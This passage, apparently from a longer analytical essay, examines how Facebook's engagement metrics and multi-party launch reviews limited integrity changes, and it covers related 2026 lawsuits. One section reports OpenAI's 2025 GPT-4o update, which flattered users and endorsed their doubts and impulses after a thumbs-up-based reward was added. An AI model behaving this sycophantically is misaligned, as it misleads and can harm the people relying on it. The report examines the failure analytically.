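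Other records have their own biases. Former employees who talk to reporters have often lost the arguments they describe. Lawyers pick court exhibits that help them win, and a company explaining its own mistake decides how much to reveal. The most reliable facts are those Facebook did not dispute in its reply to the reporting.

### A review with many vetoes

After the 2016 US election, Facebook set up integrity teams to reduce false news, spam and similar problems. It also began reviewing their proposals before launch, a process staff nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) report in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that every significant ranking change from these teams needed approval from engineering managers and the policy, legal, marketing and public-relations departments. If they couldn't agree, Zuckerberg decided. Lindsey Shepard,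 who helped create the process, said it came from a reasonable concern that engineers might let their politics influence the platform.

Facebook's ranking gave a user who reacted to 1,500 posts far more influence than one who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were much more partisan on average. A team led by Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had previously run Netflix's recommendation system, proposed a change called Sparing Sharing to reduce the spread of posts that these accounts disproportionately favoured. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, and other executives objected that this could be unfair to a Girl Scout troop that shared a lot of posts to sell cookies. People briefed on the meeting said that Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its weighting by 80 per cent.

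Kaplan told the reporters that he didn't remember the Girl Scout example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. He said he had approved other changes and tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to the process.

Engagement was only one obstacle to changes at Facebook. The Common Ground team, which worked on polarization, warned in 2018 that some of its own proposals were "antigrowth", but many of the recorded objections concerned politics. Facebook's staff had found more accounts and publishers of the kind they were targeting on the far right than on the far left, so even a measure against clickbait affected conservatives more. Uribe said the opposite was true in other countries. Even if a company stopped judging its reviewers by engagement, they could still block changes to avoid a political fight.

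### A limit set by the engagement metric

Facebook's 2018 ranking change introduced a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI), which awarded points for comments, reshares and reactions. One component of the ranking, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if a model predicted that people would comment on or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report that reducing this component for civic and health posts helped limit false content in early tests. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

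That April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other posts. In a memo afterwards, she wrote that he didn't think the company "could go broad". He was open to testing it, she wrote, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition made it hard for Stepanov's team to justify changing the objective. The downstream term promoted posts that were likely to attract comments and reshares, and MSI counted both, so removing the term would tend to lower MSI even if users were no worse off.

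The approved version also depended on software recognising a post as civic or health-related. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, says that the civic classifier missed many posts in countries at risk of violence. Staff therefore planned a month-long test of removing the downstream term for all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. They would also test two limits on reshares. They intended these measures for crises and planned to judge them by their effects on inflammatory content and misinformation, as well as on MSI and "sessions", the number of times people opened Facebook.

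Facebook did not deny Stepanov's account in its published replies. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that Facebook had an integrity team for that reason. In the internal memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, Facebook defended the 2018 change as the product of research on well-being and said it had refined the metric over time. Neither reply explains why a broader correction would have needed to preserve MSI.

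In August 2021, Facebook moved towards what the integrity team had wanted. It announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. By then, executives had their own reasons to show less politics, based on user surveys and criticism of how election protesters had used the platform before the Capitol riot of 6 January.

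Concern about engagement does not explain every refusal. TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* describes another rejected proposal, which staff put to Zuckerberg in April 2020. They wanted to demote pages that had built an audience by copying viral posts. These pages accounted for 64 per cent of the views of misinformation from pages but only 19 per cent of all page views. Per view, they showed people about 7.6 times as much misinformation as other pages. The team predicted in its presentation that logins and likes would not fall, though some researchers thought that meaningful social interactions (MSI) might drop.

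After the meeting, the team put the work aside "in favor of projects that have a clearer integrity impact". Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that researchers had pursued the idea, had not found a significant effect at first, and were free to continue. In the same meeting, Zuckerberg approved several other suggestions, including demotions tailored to each user's feedback. The stated reason for the refusal, weak evidence of benefit, was legitimate. But the team had also asked for permission to gather better evidence, and a reviewer who requires proof before allowing the research can block almost any proposal.

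### Posts that users called bad for the world

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad. Staff trained a model to predict which posts users would rate bad, then demoted those posts in a test. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that users saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often.

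The team wrote that the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and that this was why they tried another approach. In a second test, they demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

The reporting names no executive who rejected the stronger version, and the team's note suggests that no one needed to reject it. Staff knew that executives watched the sessions metric closely, so they looked for a version that would pass review. A record of formal decisions would show one proposal and one approval. The metric had already influenced which proposals reached the reviewer, as in the launch-review example, where no team submits change C.

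Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never makes a news-feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who had talked to reporters had no power to make decisions. His first point is compatible with the team's account, because a company can reject a proposal over one metric even if it also considers other factors. The report gives no figures for the fall in sessions or the difference in exposure, so outsiders can't judge how much protection Facebook gave up to keep people opening the app.

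Roose and colleagues also describe two features that the policy team blocked or restricted. One would have told people they had interacted with false news, and the other would have demoted posts that provoked hateful comments. According to people familiar with the discussions, the policy team feared that both would mainly affect right-wing publishers or their readers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, disputed this, saying the first had worked less well than Facebook hoped and the second would let opponents sabotage a publisher by filling its page with abuse. That risk is real, and creators or their rivals could exploit many other ranking penalties in the same way.

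### Election measures

In the days after the November 2020 election, staff showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. They proposed giving more weight to Facebook's internal quality scores for news publishers, which normally had only a minor role in the ranking. Zuckerberg agreed. Roose and colleagues report that mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR became more visible, while partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

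The same reviewer who had limited the downstream change seven months earlier now approved a ranking change, even though its effect on time spent was uncertain. The staff had an urgent problem, data that showed it, and a plan the company had spent months preparing, and they were asking for a temporary measure. When employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent. John Hegeman, who oversaw the feed, said the company would learn from them.

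Facebook defended the rollback mainly by saying that some emergency measures were crude. Its internal memo compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a possible threat in one neighbourhood. For example, it had limited live videos that its software flagged as possibly about the election, which also affected ordinary videos. Facebook said it had removed the measures based on careful analysis as conditions returned to normal. It kept some until February 2021 and permanently stopped recommending civic, political and newly created groups.

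This defence is more convincing for the video limit than for the publisher scores, which Facebook already used in its normal ranking. According to Nieman Lab, former employees said that managers had tired of the Civic Integrity team's criticisms and largely disbanded it. Facebook also had to bring back some protections. Immediately after the riot, it capped the ranking weight of live videos at 60, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The weight had previously gone as high as 600.

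### Deleting posts while the ranking stays the same

Item review at Facebook operates on a much larger scale than launch review, but its results are hard to interpret because the company and its critics quote different percentages. In complaints to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Haugen alleged that Facebook claimed to proactively remove over 90 per cent of the hate speech it identified, while internal records indicated that it removed 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech. In its 2021 memo, Facebook said that the prevalence of hate speech had fallen to about 0.05 per cent.

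All three figures could be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users publish 10,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 400 of them. Its software finds 380 of those 400 before any user reports them. The 10,000 posts together receive 5 million of the platform's 10 billion views.

| Figure quoted | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Share of removed posts that software found first | 380 of 400, or 95% |
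| 3 to 5% | Share of all hateful posts that Facebook removed | 400 of 10,000, or 4% |
| About 0.05% | Share of all views that went to hateful posts | 5 million of 10 billion, or 0.05% |

The third figure is the most useful for estimating the average user's exposure, but it can hide large differences between users. On TipTop, users with the most toxic feeds saw nearly four times as many toxic posts as users with the least toxic feeds. The first figure could rise to 100 per cent even if Facebook left almost all hate speech in place.

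A dispute over such claims reached a jury in New Mexico in September 2026. Facebook argued that it removes 99 per cent of content that breaks its standards, according to ETV Bharat's *New Mexico Jury Finds Facebook Liable For Deceiving Users About Privacy Protections* (2026). The article also reports that jurors found Facebook liable over privacy but did not find it proven that the company had made false claims about removing harmful content. A later summary in The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) conflicts with this, reporting that the jury also found Facebook had misled users about its handling of hate speech.

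Even accurate reviewers can examine only part of what people see. Facebook staff estimated that the company's fact-checking partners could review more than 200 posts a day, according to Stars and Stripes (2021). Only 11 of those were civic posts with over 100,000 daily views, and the staff recommended raising that number to 100.

Deleting a post also doesn't change the other posts' scores. If a reviewer removes the top post from a list of 50, the remaining 49 each move up one place. In a note in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, an employee wrote that if problematic content is often more engaging, ranking by engagement risks favouring it. According to Zuckerberg, engagement rises as posts approach the limits of the rules, so when reviewers remove posts that break the rules, posts that almost break them are likely to take their places. If Facebook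 keeps the reactions to deleted posts in its training data, the predictors can also continue to learn from those reactions.

Demotion lowers a post's score, but sometimes by too little. Merrill and Oremus report that an average post scored a few hundred points, while a small number of posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook commonly halved the score of a post it considered harmful, so a post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top. An employee described "civic demotions not working" as a "scary thought."

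*The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, an outside study by Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues, compared trends before and after Facebook began to remove false claims about vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Facebook removed some anti-vaccine content, but total engagement with such content did not fall, and the content became more misinformative. Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine content. Interest in vaccines was changing rapidly at the time, so any estimate of what would have happened without the policy is uncertain. Still, a count of deleted posts would have made the policy look more successful than it was.

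### Staff whose work has no metric

Interviews can reveal pressures that decision memos leave out. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Product teams could point to metrics that counted towards company goals, while ethical benefits were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also cut the workers off from colleagues whose help they needed, and people who raised concerns took on personal risk.

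These findings fit the records from Facebook, which measured sessions but often had no measure of civic harm. But the interviews concern AI ethics work in general, and people frustrated by their jobs may have been more willing to take part. The interviews can identify product metrics as a barrier, but they don't measure how many launches would have gone differently without it.

Facebook (2021) described its incentives more favourably in written answers to the US Senate. It said that performance ratings, which determine pay, did not depend on any single metric, and that the people who built its apps had goals for safety and the prevalence of objectionable content as well as engagement. It also said it would not consider a team successful if engagement and problematic content both rose. This system would be reasonable if the goals had comparable weight. But in the records of the downstream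 and "bad for the world" decisions, staff had to avoid losses in MSI or sessions, and neither record contains a similar minimum for reducing harm.

In May 2025, the American broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 per cent of its reviews of privacy and social risks. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complex issues.

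The 90 per cent figure doesn't measure how much risk would escape human review, because most product changes may be minor. Automation might even give the remaining reviewers more time for difficult cases, which would partly address Ben Green's complaint about overworked overseers. The questionnaire is the weak point, because if the team that wants to launch also describes the risks, the software can miss whatever the team failed to notice or had no reason to mention.

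### Testers' doubts at OpenAI

A company can overrule its testers without anyone intending harm, as OpenAI did in 2025. On 25 April, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that its standard evaluations had looked good and that users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update based on the user data and later called this the wrong decision.

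OpenAI had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results were favourable. The last change would give testers authority they had lacked in April, but the post-mortem does not report how well the new policy worked.

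### How reviewers prevailed

Facebook's reviewers also won some arguments. The longest documented one was over the angry reaction. In July 2019, staff began circulating a proposal to cut the ranking weight of several emoji reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. According to Merrill and Oremus, a staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out" because the proposal distinguished between emotions. Staff raised the idea again that year without success.

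The integrity staff succeeded in 2020 through persistence and better evidence, when Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero. The dispute had been about politics and misinformation, but further research found that people disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, which was evidence that the reaction made Facebook worse for its users. The cut turned out not to reduce activity on Facebook.

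Their success with downstream MSI for civic and health posts is more impressive, because staff could directly measure the benefit as a reduction in the spread of false content. They also obtained changes in countries facing violence. In comments on the post about the Big Levers experiment, an employee reported that Facebook had demoted posts far along a chain of reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and had found less inflammatory content as a result. In both cases, staff could measure the harm, and the change was narrow enough for executives to accept. The published records do not show that these reviewers had the right to release a change independently.

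Executives also sometimes accepted a decline in an engagement measure. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on Facebook fell after the 2018 ranking change, as the company had predicted. Facebook kept the change, partly because comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Keeping it required the chief executive's support from the beginning. Because Facebook accepted a decline in one engagement measure to help others, the decision is weak evidence that it would accept a loss across all of them.

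Integrity staff had wanted to stop rewarding outrage, but the later reduction in political content was much broader and affected news in general. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes a series of changes that gave news and civic content lower priority. The paper also warns of a drawback, since exposure to news increases people's knowledge and reduces their misperceptions.

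Meta's correction of housing adverts remains the clearest case of reviewers having both a separate metric and outside authority. The settlement with the Justice Department set the variance limits, and Guidehouse checked compliance with them. Meta could not drop the correction just because it reduced an advert's reach. No integrity team in the leaked papers had a comparable legal limit to cite when executives asked about MSI.

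### The 2026 trials

American courts have begun to put similar outside pressure on how companies design feeds for teenagers. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a 20-year-old woman who said their platforms had addicted her as a child. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury also found that the companies knew their design was dangerous and had failed to warn users. The jury held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the harm and YouTube for 30 per cent.

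The plaintiff's lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents about attracting young people. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one in which the company's plan for winning over teenagers was to "bring them in as tweens". According to a second document, 11-year-olds were four times more likely to return to Instagram than to rival apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These exhibits are evidence of what Meta wanted and measured, but they are less informative about launch review because they don't describe a reviewer objecting to a particular change.

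The verdict also doesn't isolate the recommender's effect, because the plaintiff blamed notifications and autoplay as well as the algorithm, and the jury had to judge one person's injuries. Meta said teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), and Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube. Both companies pointed to their safety features. The jury awarded $6 million in total, a tiny sum for companies of their size.

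The judge refused in June to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

Later penalties were much larger. In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harms to young people, according to Scripps News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026). With an earlier jury award, the total in that case was $942 million. CBS News' *Jury finds Facebook liable of deceiving users in Cambridge Analytica case* reports that the court also ordered age verification and time limits. Meta could impose both without changing how it ranks posts. That month, Meta also agreed to pay up to $18 billion and change Instagram and Facebook to settle claims by nearly every US state and territory.

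Such sums could affect future launch reviews by making the company lose money when it harms users. In Gujarat, the plants that faced the harshest penalties made nearly all the cuts in pollution. But a company can spend years in a lawsuit before it learns what a design decision cost, while an engineer sees the change in sessions within days.

By the end of October, Meta had settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles case, which left Snap as the only defendant expected to face trial. Thousands of similar cases were pending. A company that settles before trial avoids having its documents shown to a jury, so more settlements may leave outsiders with fewer records of how these companies make release decisions.
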